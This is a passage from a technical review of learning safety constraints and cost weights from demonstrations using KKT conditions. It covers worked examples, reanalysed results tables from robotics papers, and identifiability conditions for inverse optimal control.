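In this example, it takes two demonstrations to reveal that the weights are wrong. If the target for x moves from 4 to 8, the demonstrator stops at about (3.33, −0.33), which is also on the line x + y = 3. Assuming equal weights, the learner infers the same slope as before but places the boundary at 2x + y = 6.33. No single half-plane has both boundaries, so if the learner requires the exact KKT conditions, it finds no solution, which shows that one of its assumptions is false.

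In practice, learners seldom require demonstrations to be exactly optimal, because real ones are imperfect. Chou and colleagues instead minimise the total error in stationarity and complementary slackness. With the wrong weights, doing this for the two demonstrations here gives the constraint 2x + y ≤ 6.33, which puts the second demonstration on the boundary and treats the first as slightly imperfect. Adding the second demonstration has made the learned constraint more dangerous, because it now permits (2, 2), which the learner with one demonstration had correctly ruled out. The remaining error looks just like the error from a clumsy demonstrator.

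A flexible constraint family can also hide the conflict. If the learner is allowed to add obstacles until the demonstrations fit, it can explain the second demonstration with an obstacle that doesn't exist.

### Shifting the weights in eight obstacle scenes

Chaubey, Verdoja and Kyrki (2024), in *Jointly Learning Cost and Constraints from Demonstrations for Safe Trajectory Generation*, measured how a wrong assumed cost affects the learned constraints. They simulated a point mass moving in a plane around rectangular obstacles. The eight scenes had one to three obstacles and two to six demonstrations each. The learner was given the dynamics and the speed and acceleration limits, and had to infer the obstacles from the demonstrations.

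The cost was quadratic, with four state weights that summed to 1, two for position and two for velocity, plus weights on the controls. To imitate an engineer who sets weights by hand, Chaubey and colleagues added a small number σ to one position weight and subtracted it from the other. They left the demonstrations unchanged and gave the learner the shifted weights as if they were exact. They counted a run as converged if it found a feasible solution within ten minutes.

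They compared the learned obstacles with the true ones by area. Precision is the share of the learned area that really is obstacle, and recall is the share of the true obstacle area that the learner found. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the learned and true obstacles share, divided by the total area they cover. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The last column below is the F1 score calculated from the average precision and recall in the table, and is not in the paper.

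| Shift σ | Runs converged | Precision | Recall | IoU | F1 as reported | F1 from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.010 | 37.5% | 0.667 | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.994 | 0.568 |
| −0.005 | 37.5% | 0.993 | 0.750 | 0.744 | 0.996 | 0.855 |
| −0.001 | 50% | 0.750 | 0.744 | 0.744 | 0.996 | 0.747 |
| 0 (true cost) | 100% | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| +0.001 | 75% | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.869 | 0.997 | 0.872 |
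| +0.005 | 37.5% | 0.565 | 0.500 | 0.494 | 0.994 | 0.531 |
| +0.010 | 37.5% | 0.391 | 0.250 | 0.244 | 0.987 | 0.305 |
| +0.020 | 12.5% | 0.391 | 0.247 | 0.242 | 0.983 | 0.303 |

With the true cost, every run converged and the IoU was 0.994. With a shift of +0.005, half a percent of the total state weight, three of the eight scenes converged and the IoU fell to 0.494. With a shift of +0.02, one scene converged and the IoU was 0.242.

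The reported F1 scores hardly change, which Chaubey and colleagues take as a sign that the method keeps precision and recall in balance. But the scores are inconsistent with the table's other columns. The table gives an average F1 of 0.983 where the average recall is 0.247. An average of F1 scores can differ from the F1 of the averages, but with that recall, the average F1 over the same scenes can't exceed 0.40.

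The most likely explanation is that the F1 average leaves out scenes where the learned and true obstacles don't overlap, since F1 is undefined there. Recall supports this because it is always very close to a multiple of 1/8, as expected if the learner found nearly all of the obstacle area in some scenes and none in the rest. At +0.02, that would mean it found the obstacles in two scenes out of eight. Dividing the total IoU between those two scenes gives 0.968 each, which corresponds to an F1 of 0.984. The same calculation reproduces the reported F1 in every row to within 0.001.

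If this reading is right, a wrong cost made the learner fail completely in some scenes rather than slightly in all of them. At +0.005, it mapped four scenes almost perfectly and missed the obstacles completely in the other four. That is much worse for planning than eight maps with slightly misplaced edges, because a planner will drive through an obstacle that is missing from its map.

In the half-plane example, a small error in the weights turned the boundary only a little. The difference probably comes from the shape of the constraint. The sides of these rectangles can't tilt to absorb an error in the cost gradient, so stationarity fails all along the path, even in open space. The solver then has to select the moments at which to attribute this failure to an obstacle, and a small change in the weights can change which moments it selects.

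This may also be why so few runs converged. The method minimises the stationarity error but doesn't require it to be zero, so in principle the problem is still solvable with the wrong weights. But the wrong weights remove the zero-error solution at which a solver could stop at once. Convergence was a poor guide to success. At −0.005, only three runs converged, but the recall suggests that the learner found the obstacles in six scenes.

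The results depend on the sign of the shift. A shift of −0.005 left the IoU at 0.744, while +0.005 lowered it to 0.494. The negative shift was also less harmful at 0.01, but the positive shift was less harmful at 0.001. Chaubey and colleagues offer no explanation, and each gap amounts to only one or two of the eight scenes, so the asymmetry may be due to the particular layouts. They also shifted only two weights, always in opposite directions. The experiment shows that an error of half a percent can ruin the result, but it is too limited to support a general estimate of how much error is tolerable.

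When Chaubey and colleagues began by estimating the cost weights from the parts of the demonstrations where no unknown constraint seemed to be active, all eight runs converged and the IoU returned to 0.994. The demonstrations were noiseless and were generated using exactly the kind of cost that the learner was fitting.

### Accurate reward values with inaccurate gradients

KKT methods use the gradient of the cost, which can be wrong even when the cost's value is nearly right everywhere. Suppose the learner in the two-number example has the true weights, but its cost function includes a small ripple, 0.01 × sin(400x). The ripple never changes the cost by more than 0.01, but it can change the slope in x by as much as 4. The gradient at the demonstrator's choice could then be anything from (−8, −4) to (0, −4), depending on where the ripple's peaks fall. A gradient of (−8, −4) gives the constraint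 2x + y ≤ 5, the same false constraint that assuming equal weights produced.

This matters for neural networks, which people usually train to match values. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on Counterfactual KKT, which uses the reward both in its stationarity condition and to find better alternatives to the expert's behaviour. They replaced the exact reward with a neural network in both places. One network learned only to predict the reward values. The other had the same architecture, but its training also penalised any difference between its gradient and the true one.

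The table gives the average number of steps per 1,000 in which the final policy broke the true constraint, with the standard deviation over ten random seeds.

| Task | Exact reward | Network fitted to values | Network fitted to values and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 2.8 ± 0.9 | 7.1 ± 13.8 | 2.3 ± 0.5 |
| Ant, joint-speed limit | 15.3 ± 4.2 | 89.4 ± 40.2 | 67.0 ± 19.4 |
| Hopper, foot-angle limit | 17.6 ± 21.2 | 65.1 ± 26.9 | 37.3 ± 30.3 |
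| Half-cheetah, position limit | 54.3 ± 48.9 | 133.5 ± 32.7 | 51.1 ± 33.9 |
| Walker, speed limit | 74.3 ± 56.3 | 138.0 ± 76.4 | 100.2 ± 76.5 |

When the network was fitted only to values, average violations rose in all five tasks, by factors of about 1.9 to 5.8. In two tasks this eliminated the advantage over the older method, ICSDICE, which averaged 82 violations for the ant with the joint-speed limit and 83 for the half-cheetah. The half-cheetah and the walker also earned more reward than they did under the exact reward function. The rise in both violations and reward suggests that the learned constraint had become too permissive, letting the policy collect reward in forbidden states.

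Fitting the gradients lowered average violations in every task, but the variation between seeds is large. The half-cheetah's improvement is well beyond what chance would produce, while the walker's could easily be noise. In two tasks, violations fell back to about the level seen with the exact reward. The ant with the joint-speed limit still had more than four times as many violations as with the exact reward, and its standard deviations are too small for noise to explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method can remain effective with a learned reward if the gradients are right, but their results support this only for some tasks.

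The experiment measures how much damage an imperfect copy of a known reward does, not whether a learner could recover an unknown reward from behaviour. Both networks trained on observed rewards, so each training example included the number the expert was trying to maximise. A learner that has only the expert's behaviour lacks those numbers. The better network also trained on the gradients of the true reward function, and anyone who can compute those already has the function, or at least everything about it that the KKT conditions use. Zhang and colleagues list the known, differentiable reward among the limitations of their method.

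### Related tests from 2025 and 2026

More recently, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to that of Chaubey and colleagues. In *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, they learn constraints from video by tracking points on the objects in view. They report a test of robustness to a misspecified objective, in which a simulated car has to keep its distance from an obstacle. They give the learner three candidate cost terms (squared movement of the tracked points, distance from the goal and path length) and let it fit the weights along with the constraint, rather than giving it a wrong cost.

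The learner gave squared movement a weight of 1, distance from the goal 0.063 and path length zero. Its error in the required clearance was 0.012 metres, compared with 0.011 when it had the fixed cost. This is encouraging evidence for learning the weights, at least when the right term is on the list, but it doesn't show that a wrong cost is harmless. Qiu and colleagues also say that the assumed objective need not fully explain what the expert wants. The two-number example is a reason for caution about that claim, because an objective with the right terms but the wrong weights produced a false constraint.

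Two other studies vary the cost but don't measure how this affects a learned constraint. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) starts from a rough guess at the cost and refines it using an expert's behaviour. In a stock-keeping problem with three cost parameters, the guess was wrong by up to 100%, and the recovered cost moved further from the true cost as that error grew. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) considers several agents that interact in a noisy linear system, each with its own quadratic cost. When errors in the recovered cost parameters are small, performance gets worse in proportion to the error. The paper leaves games with constraints to future work.

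The theory for constraints mostly covers errors other than a wrong cost. Qiu and colleagues bound the error in a learned distance or angle limit when the tracking and the dynamics model are slightly off, but they assume known cost weights. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar local result, that a small change in the dynamics model moves the recovered constraint by a roughly proportional amount if the solution is well behaved. The same argument should work for cost weights, since they enter the same stationarity condition, but only for changes small enough to leave the active constraints the same. The sudden failures in the eight obstacle scenes suggest that this range can be very narrow.

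Even an exact cost does not make a learned constraint reliable everywhere. *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Misspecification* shows that inferred constraints can lead to unsafe movements when the dynamics differ between training and use. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) explains one reason why constraints depend on the dynamics. Even when the reward is given, the learner recovers all the states from which failure is unavoidable, not just the failures themselves. For a car, these include states where it is too close to a wall to stop at its current speed. A car with better brakes could safely enter some of these states, while one with worse brakes would need to stay further from the wall.

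## Learning constraints when the cost weights are uncertain

The 2020 KKT method of Chou and colleagues also works with a cost uncertainty set W instead of exact weights. For example, W might restrict each weight to between 0.01 and 3. The learner searches for weights w in W, constraint parameters θ and multipliers that together satisfy the KKT conditions of every demonstration.

An earlier method by Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger also used the KKT conditions to infer a cost and a constraint together. Chou and colleagues describe that method as limited to convex constraints and to constraint parameters picked from a finite list fixed in advance. Their own method searches a continuous range of parameters and also covers non-convex constraints, such as staying outside a box.

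### Turning the weights into unknowns

Stationarity is the only KKT condition that contains the cost, so it is the only one that changes. For a weighted sum of known terms it becomes

w₁∇φ₁(z) + w₂∇φ₂(z) + … + Σλᵢ∇gᵢ(z, θ) + Σνⱼ∇hⱼ(z) = 0.

As in ordinary cost inference, z is fixed, so the cost part of the equation is linear in the unknown weights. The terms φ may be complicated functions of the state, as long as the cost is affine in the weights, meaning a weighted sum of the terms plus perhaps a constant. An unknown exponent inside one of the terms would violate this condition.

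For the choice (2, 1) in the two-number example, the cost gradient is (−4w₁, −2w₂). Each positive ratio r = w₂/w₁ gives a different half-plane, 2x + ry ≤ 4 + r, and one demonstration provides no reason to prefer one over another.

All the demonstrations share the same weights, so a second demonstration can rule out some ratios. A learner that fixed the ratio at 1 could not exactly explain the earlier pair of choices, (2, 1) and about (3.33, −0.33). Only the line x + y = 3 passes through both choices, and only r = 2 gives a boundary with that slope. A learner that treats the weights as unknown therefore recovers both the constraint and the ratio.

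### Constraints with unknown offsets

The difficulty of the search depends on how θ enters the constraint. In the easier case, the learner knows the orientation of each face of the constraint but not its position, called the offset. Examples are a wall known to run north to south, or a box with sides parallel to the axes. Moving a face doesn't change its gradient, so the multiplier λ in the stationarity condition also multiplies a known number.

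Two either-or choices remain. The first is complementary slackness, which involves the multiplier and the gap between the state and the boundary. The method adds two binary variables, s₁ and s₂, and a large constant M, and requires

λ ≤ M s₁,  gap ≤ M s₂,  s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1.

At most one of the binary variables can equal 1, so at least one of the two quantities must be zero.

The second choice arises because a state is outside a box if it lies beyond any one of the faces. Only a face that is keeping the state out can push on the trajectory. A further binary variable q selects such a face, and the stationarity condition then contains the product of q and the face's push L. If L is known to lie between m and M, the method can replace the product with a new variable R that satisfies

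mq ≤ R ≤ Mq,

L − M(1 − q) ≤ R ≤ L − m(1 − q).

The replacement is exact because the first line forces R to be 0 when q = 0, and the second line forces R to equal L when q = 1.

The remaining problem is a mixed-integer linear program, as it is when the weights are known. Unknown weights add a few continuous variables but no new products of unknowns. The solver returns values for both θ and w.

### Constraints with unknown slopes or shapes

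The problem is harder when unknown parameters multiply the state, as with a half-plane of unknown slope or an ellipse of unknown width. The stationarity condition then contains products of λ and θ, which have no exact linear replacement because both variables are continuous. The learner could solve the nonlinear problem directly, but this can be slow.

Chou and colleagues instead relax the problem by replacing the whole product with a free variable ℓ, which must be zero wherever the constraint is slack. This changes nothing at states away from the constraint boundary, but at states on the boundary ℓ can point in any direction, even one that the product could never take for a constraint with parameters θ.

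The relaxed problem accepts every θ that the exact problem accepts, and usually some others, so safety queries remain reliable. If the learner requires a state to be unsafe and the relaxed problem has no solution, the exact problem has none either, so the state must be safe. But values of θ and the weights taken from the relaxed problem might not be valid in the exact problem, so the method returns neither.

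The two-number example shows how much information the relaxation can lose. The relaxed equations are −4w₁ + ℓ₁ = 0 and −2w₂ + ℓ₂ = 0, and some ℓ solves them for any weights and any slope of the boundary. The learner can still tell that the constraint is active, because the cost gradient isn't zero, so the boundary must pass through (2, 1). But the boundary could be any line through that point, and either side of it could be safe, so the learner can't classify any other point, even if it knows the weights exactly.

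The relaxed method uses the cost only to find where a trajectory touches the boundary. That can be enough if there are many points of contact. Safety queries based on two demonstrations recovered the whole elliptical zone around the glassware, probably because a path that follows a curved boundary touches it at many states.

### What the learner can compute in each case

Chou and colleagues summarise the options in a table with three cases. In all three, the cost is affine in the weights and may be nonlinear in the state.

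In the first case, the constraint consists of flat faces with unknown offsets, such as one or more boxes. The learner can recover θ and w, and can test whether a single state or a block of states is guaranteed safe or unsafe. To extract a safe block around a chosen state, it finds the nearest point that is unsafe under some constraint consistent with the demonstrations. Everything closer than that point is guaranteed safe.

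The second case also has an unknown offset, but the constraint is a nonlinear function of the state. One example from the paper is

The constraint is 2(x⁴ + y⁴) − 5(x³ + y³) + 5(x − 1)³ + 5(y + 1)³ ≤ θ or the reverse inequality, depending on which side is safe.

The learner can still recover θ and w and test single states. It can't extract blocks, because that search also treats the state as an unknown, which would bring the nonlinear function into the program. In the third case, unknown parameters multiply functions of the state, and the learner can only test single states.

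The table covers what a solver can compute. The precision of the answers depends on the demonstrations, which must reach the constraint's boundary to be informative.

### Why the weights need a scale and a sign

Unless the cost weights are restricted, they can all be zero, which gives the constant objective that Keshavarz and colleagues excluded. If the multipliers are also zero, stationarity holds for any trajectory, so any constraint that the demonstrations satisfy is a possible explanation. The learner can then infer little more than that the visited states are safe.

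The learner can rule out all-zero weights by fixing one weight at 1, making the weights sum to 1, or giving each weight a positive lower bound. Because only the ratios of the weights matter, fixing the scale doesn't exclude the true cost as long as its weights can be rescaled to satisfy the chosen rule.

A lower bound alone is riskier if the learner tolerates imperfect demonstrations and minimises the total error in the KKT conditions. That error scales in proportion to the weights and multipliers, so with weights between 0.01 and 3, the learner could reduce it by a factor of up to 300 just by shrinking them all together, without explaining the behaviour any better. Making the weights sum to 1 prevents this.

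The sign of the weights matters too. With weights of −1 and −2, the demonstrator in the two-number example is trying to get away from (4, 2) rather than towards it. The cost gradient at (2, 1) becomes (4, 4), so stationarity gives the constraint x + y ≥ 3, the reverse of the true one. Under these weights (2, 1) isn't a local optimum, because the demonstrator could get further from (4, 2) by moving along the line x + y = 3. But it still satisfies the KKT conditions, which don't account for curvature. If W includes both these weights and the true ones, every point off the line is safe under one set of weights and unsafe under the other.

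### Guaranteed sets that hold for all admissible weights

Let F(W) be the set of constraint parameters θ for which some weights in W, along with suitable multipliers, satisfy the KKT conditions of all the demonstrations. F(W) replaces F in the definitions of the guaranteed sets. The queries work as before, except that the solver can also vary the weights when searching for an explanation that contradicts the proposed label.

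The earlier proof that these sets are conservative still holds when the learner doesn't know the exact cost, as long as W contains the true weights. The true constraint then belongs to F(W), and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

Suppose the learner in the two-number example knows that w₂/w₁ is between 1 and 4. For a given ratio r, a point is unsafe if

2(x − 2) + r(y − 1) > 0.

For any given point (x, y), the left side changes linearly with r. If it is positive at both ends of the range, it is positive everywhere in between, so the learner only has to check r = 1 and r = 4. These two values give the boundaries 2x + y = 5 and x + 2y = 4. A point is guaranteed unsafe if 2x + y > 5 and x + 2y > 4, guaranteed safe if neither inequality holds, and undecided if only one does.

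| Point | 2x + y (limit 5) | x + 2y (limit 4) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 7 | 5 | Guaranteed unsafe |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | Guaranteed safe |
| (3, 0) | 6 | 3 | Undecided |

The undecided point (3, 0) lies on the true boundary, so it is safe. The undecided region consists of two wedges that meet at (2, 1) and together cover about a fifth of the directions leading away from that point.

If the weights are known only to be positive, the guaranteed unsafe set shrinks to the quadrant above and to the right of (2, 1), and the guaranteed safe set to the opposite quadrant. Points in the other two quadrants are undecided. For example, (3, 0.9) is guaranteed unsafe when the ratio of the weights is known to be between 1 and 4, but undecided when the ratio can be any positive number.

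The quadrant survives because, for any positive weights, a small move up or to the right from (2, 1) brings the demonstrator closer to its target of (4, 2), so something must have prevented all such moves. The weights matter only for moves that improve one number and worsen the other.

Widening the uncertainty set can never enlarge the guaranteed sets. Suppose that W′ contains all the weights in W and perhaps some more.

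1. If some weights in W explain the demonstrations with a constraint θ, the same weights are available in W′. So F(W′) contains everything in F(W).
2. A state in the guaranteed safe set for W′ is safe under every θ in F(W′), and therefore under every θ in F(W).
3. That state is thus also in the guaranteed safe set for W. The same argument applies to the guaranteed unsafe set.

Chou and colleagues note that uncertainty about the cost can only reduce what a learner can establish about a constraint. A narrower range of cost weights may produce larger guaranteed sets, but the guarantee doesn't hold if the range leaves out the true weights.

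In the worst case, no weights in the range explain the demonstrations, so F(W) is empty. The safety query then finds no explanation in which any state is unsafe, so it labels every state guaranteed safe, while the opposite query labels every state guaranteed unsafe. This happened to the learner that assumed equal weights and saw two demonstrations. A planner that ran only the safety query would accept any route, so the learner should first check that the demonstrations have at least one explanation.

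### Two weights against twenty

More unknown weights don't necessarily mean that the learner finds out less. Chou and colleagues showed this with the point robot and the box-shaped obstacle, which they had recovered completely from two paths when the cost was known. They repeated the inference with two different uncertainty sets.

The first set had two weights, one for the squared horizontal steps and one for the squared vertical steps, and each could be anything from −5 to 5. The second set had twenty weights, each between 0.001 and 5, for the even powers of the horizontal and vertical steps from the 2nd to the 20th.

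With two weights, both guaranteed sets were empty except for the visited states, which are safe by assumption. With twenty weights, the learner recovered the whole obstacle, as it had with a known cost.

Chou and colleagues attribute the failure to negative weights. If both weights are −1, longer paths have a lower cost, so the robot has a reason to make a detour even where there is no obstacle. They conclude that the range of behaviours an uncertainty set can produce matters more than the number of weights in it. All twenty terms in the second set penalise long steps, so every combination of them favours short paths.

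However, the experiment can't show whether negative weights emptied the guaranteed sets. The range from −5 to 5 also lets both weights be zero, which would have emptied the sets on its own, and the second set excludes zero as well as negative values.

The shape of the constraint also helps explain why twenty weights did no harm. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-number example faces the limit x ≤ 2 instead of x + y ≤ 3, and the learner knows that the limit has the form x ≤ b. The demonstrator chooses (2, 2), where the cost gradient is (−4w₁, 0). Stationarity gives λ = 4w₁, which is positive for any positive w₁, so the limit must be active and b = 2. The learner therefore infers the same limit whatever the weights are, although the multiplier changes with them. When the learner must also infer the slope of the boundary, it relies on the direction of the cost gradient, which depends on the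 weights.

A similar argument applies at each bend in the robot's path. Any positive mixture of the twenty terms favours keeping the steps along each axis equal over time. If the vertical steps change while the robot is below its speed limit, an obstacle must be pushing the path up or down, and the direction is the same for every mixture. Because the sides of the box are parallel to the axes, the learner can tell which side is active from this direction alone.

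*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020), from later the same year, makes the role of the multiplier clearer. It computes the full set of constraints that fit the demonstrations. For obstacles made of boxes, the algorithm finds the largest block of parameter values that all satisfy the KKT conditions, removes it, and repeats until no such values are left. The paper proves that the algorithm finishes after a finite number of rounds.

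The calculation is manageable because an offset can vary only if its multiplier is zero. A positive multiplier means that the trajectory touches the corresponding face, which fixes the face's position. Uncertain weights therefore leave an offset fixed unless some admissible weights explain the behaviour without a positive multiplier on that face.

The same paper warns that the guaranteed safe set can be tiny or split into disconnected pieces, leaving no guaranteed safe route to the goal, so it uses probabilities instead of a strict guarantee. The learner starts with a prior probability for each possible constraint, discards the constraints that don't fit the demonstrations, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Chou and colleagues say their framework can also learn unknown cost parameters. If it used the same rule for uncertain weights, it would discount a constraint that only one extreme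 set of weights could explain no more than one that nearly all the weights could explain.

### The quadrotor experiment

In the original paper's largest test of uncertain weights, a simulated quadrotor carries a delicate payload between buildings, and the learner must infer 23 constraint parameters from six demonstrations. Ten parameters describe the position and size of two buildings, twelve are upper and lower limits on the quadrotor's three angles and their rates of change, and one limits the size of the control input.

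Chou and colleagues generated the demonstrations by minimising the squared changes in the three position coordinates and the three angular velocities, with a true weight of 1 on each of the six terms. The learner was given these terms but only a range for each weight, 0.01 to 3, so the ratio of any two weights could be anything from 1/300 to 300. It started with one box for each constraint, found that no solution existed, and added a second box for the buildings.

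Solving for all the parameters took 19.4 seconds on a laptop. Testing a single state took 26.6 seconds on average, so checking a route of 100 states one at a time would take about 44 minutes. Extracting a block of guaranteed safe space took 43 seconds. Chou and colleagues instead extracted these blocks in advance and gave them to a trajectory optimiser, which planned new safe flights within them.

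They compared the results with their own earlier method, which samples lower-cost trajectories and was given the exact cost function. The two methods did about equally well on some simpler constraints, such as limits on angular velocity. The sampling method had trouble with the buildings and with unsafe sets in general, because a quadrotor can't change its position without first changing its velocity, which makes it hard to sample trajectories that show that a particular state is unsafe. It also had difficulty identifying which of several constraints a trajectory had broken, so its accuracy fluctuated with the samples it drew.

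The KKT method thus did better with less knowledge of the cost. But the two methods also use different evidence, so the comparison can't show how much the uncertainty limited learning. Measuring that effect would require two runs of the KKT method on the same six demonstrations, one with the exact weights and one with the range. The theory predicts only that the learner can't establish more in the second run than in the first.

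The test was also favourable for learning with uncertain weights. All 23 unknowns are offsets, the type of parameter that could still be learned with twenty unknown weights in the point-robot example, and the range safely included the true weights. A sloping roof of unknown pitch would have been harder to learn, because the learner would have needed the relaxed problem.

### Unknown weights with several agents

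Later work still starts from the assumption that the cost is known. Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions*, extend the KKT method to agents that have to avoid one another. The demonstrations are local Nash equilibria, in which no agent can lower its own cost by slightly changing its trajectory while the others keep theirs fixed. Each agent therefore has its own set of KKT conditions, and the learner has to satisfy all of them at once. The problem statement assumes that every agent's cost is known, and the same conservativeness proof applies.

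The paper then adds one simulation with unknown weights. Two agents move in a plane under a nonlinear limit on their relative position, with an unknown offset whose true value is 2. Each agent's cost is the sum of agent 1's squared steps, agent 2's squared steps multiplied by an unknown weight, and both agents' squared controls. The other weights are fixed at 1, which rules out the all-zero cost. Both unknown weights have a true value of 0.73. The learner recovered the offset in 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds when the costs were known.

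The weights in this test have no effect on the agents' behaviour, so the result isn't evidence that an unknown weight is easy to handle. Agent 1's unknown weight multiplies agent 2's steps, which agent 1 doesn't control, so the weight drops out of agent 1's stationarity condition.

Agent 2's weight does multiply its own steps. But these agents have single-integrator dynamics, which means that the control is simply the velocity. With a time interval of 0.5, each step is half the control, and the squared step is a quarter of the squared control. If the unknown weight is w, the part of agent 2's cost that it can influence is

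(1 + w/4) × the sum of its squared controls.

Changing w only rescales this cost, so any positive value leads to the same behaviour and the same constraint. The learner could therefore recover the offset without learning anything about w. The test would have been more informative if the unknown weight had affected the agents' paths, for example by applying to a competing aim such as staying near the centre of a lane.

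In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared their method with one that treats the constraint as a cost with an unknown weight. The second method gives each agent a penalty that grows as the agents get closer, rather than imposing a hard limit, and learns only the penalty's weight. Over 100 pairs of start and goal positions, 36% of its plans broke the true distance limit, while none of the plans based on the learned constraint did. However, Zhang and colleagues' method had the advantage of being given both the exact cost and the shape of the limit.

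Other multi-agent methods infer costs and constraints together. According to Zhang and colleagues, one chooses from a finite list of hypotheses and another produces a probability distribution over the unknown parameters. Neither guarantees that the learned safe set lies inside the true one.

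## Identifying the cost weights when the constraints are known

A parameter is identifiable if ideal, noiseless data leave only one possible value for it, perhaps up to a stated change such as multiplying all the weights by the same number. The unknown weight in the two-agent test was not identifiable, because changing it did not change the agents' paths. If the learner knows the constraints, whether it can identify the weights depends largely on which constraints the demonstrator touches.

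### Identifying a cost, fitting it and predicting with it

An inverse problem is solvable if at least one set of weights explains the data, and the weights are identifiable if only one does. In *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, Zhang, Umenberger and Hu (2018) treat these questions separately, first showing that their problem is well posed and then giving sufficient conditions for a unique solution.

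A learner can predict behaviour well without identifying the correct cost. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, study a controller with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and no inequality constraints. The controller replans at every step and carries out only the first action of each plan. They fix the scale of the cost and ask whether the observed actions determine the remaining parameters.

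In their simplest example, the system has one state, one control and three unknown cost parameters. The action is always a straight-line function of the state, u = Mx + b, so even unlimited observations give the learner only two numbers, M and b, which aren't enough to determine the three parameters. But two observations at different states are enough to predict the action at every other state.

More generally, Jin and colleagues prove that all costs that reproduce the observed actions also produce the same actions as each other on the line through any two observed states, the plane through any three, and so on. This holds as long as the dynamics and the planning horizon stay the same.

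### Stationarity as a linear system

With known constraints, the stationarity condition is linear in the unknown weights and multipliers, and it takes the form

Aw + Bλ + Cν = 0, with λ ≥ 0 and w ≥ 0 but not all zero.

The columns of A are the gradients of the cost terms, those of B are the gradients of the active inequality constraints, and those of C are the gradients of the equality constraints.

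Only the ratios of the weights matter, so the weights can be identified at best up to scale. This happens when the weights in all admissible solutions differ only by a positive scale factor, even if the multipliers aren't unique. This test is exact only for convex problems, where the KKT conditions are sufficient.

The rank of the combined matrix [A B C], which is its number of independent columns, gives a quick check on whether any weights could explain the data. If all the columns are independent, the only solution is zero, so no weights can. *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* (2025) therefore describes a rank below the number of columns as a sign that the problem can be solved. One method it discusses adjusts a noisy human movement until the matrix loses rank, then solves for the weights.

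If the rank is exactly one less than the number of columns, the solutions form a single line, so the weights are identified up to scale. If the rank is lower, many sets of weights may be solutions, although requiring the weights and multipliers to be non-negative can still narrow the range.

### How active constraints reveal or hide the weights

In the two-number example, the cost gradient at the observed choice (2, 1) is (−4w₁, −2w₂). The table shows which weights explain this choice under different known constraints.

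| Known constraints | Multipliers at (2, 1) | Values of w₂/w₁ that fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| x + y ≤ 3 | 4w₁, which must equal 2w₂ | 2 |
| x + y ≤ 3 and x ≤ 2 | 2w₂ and 4w₁ − 2w₂ | Up to 2 |
| x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 1 | 4w₁ and 2w₂ | Every positive ratio |

When the only limit is x + y ≤ 3, the active constraint helps the learner. Without a constraint, the demonstrator would go to (4, 2) whatever its weights, so the learner would find out nothing about them. The limit forces the demonstrator to trade x off against y, and the learner can infer from the point the demonstrator chooses that the ratio of the weights is 2.

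The limits x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 1 meet at the corner (2, 1). The demonstrator wants to increase both x and y, and each has its own limit, so it stops at the corner whichever it values more. The optimality conditions give two equations in four unknowns, the two weights and the two multipliers, and each multiplier can adjust to match whatever weight the learner proposes.

The constraints x + y ≤ 3 and x ≤ 2 together give an intermediate case. The multiplier on x ≤ 2 is 4w₁ − 2w₂, which can't be negative, so the ratio w₂/w₁ can't exceed 2. With a higher ratio, the demonstrator would care enough about y to move up the line x + y = 3, away from (2, 1).

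The same counting works for a trajectory with T steps, m controls at each step and p cost weights. After allowing for the multipliers on the dynamics, stationarity leaves mT equations for the weights and the multipliers of the active inequality constraints. To identify the weights, at least p − 1 equations must remain after subtracting one for each active constraint at each step. If a driver holds the accelerator to the floor throughout a race, no equations remain, and the recording may be compatible with a wide range of preferences about speed and fuel.

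In *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints*, Yu and Wang (2026) study linear systems whose controls have known upper and lower limits. They fix the weight on control effort to remove the scale ambiguity. They prove that if every small change in the true weights changes the observed behaviour to first order, the weights are locally identifiable, meaning that no other weights close to them produce the same behaviour.

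In the two-number example, suppose w₁ is fixed at 1 and w₂ = r. Under the limit x + y ≤ 3, the demonstrator chooses

x = 4 − 3r/(1 + r), y = 2 − 3/(1 + r).

At r = 2, y rises by about 1/3 and x falls by the same amount for each unit increase in r, so r can be inferred from the behaviour. At the corner formed by x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 1, the choice doesn't change with r.

With the limits x + y ≤ 3 and x ≤ 2, the choice stays at (2, 1) until r reaches 2 and then starts to move. The choice has no single rate of change at r = 2, so the sensitivity test doesn't apply there. Yu and Wang warn that this can happen when a change in the weights changes which constraints are active. They also prove that similar weights always produce similar behaviour, but identifying the weights requires similar behaviour to imply similar weights, which fails at the corner because different values of r give the same choice.

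### A rank condition for constrained trajectories

*A Differential Dynamic Programming Framework for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a rank condition for recovering cost weights from demonstrations with general known constraints. The learner sees a recording of part of a trajectory. Its unknowns are the p cost weights and, for each state variable, a number describing how that variable's value at the end of the recording affects later costs. If the rank of a matrix calculated from the recording equals the number of unknowns, a formula gives the weights.

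The condition was tested on a linear system with two states, one control and three cost weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A known constraint kept the product of the first state and the control between -0.1 and 0.1. The problem had five unknowns, and the matrix reached rank five once the learner had observed five steps.

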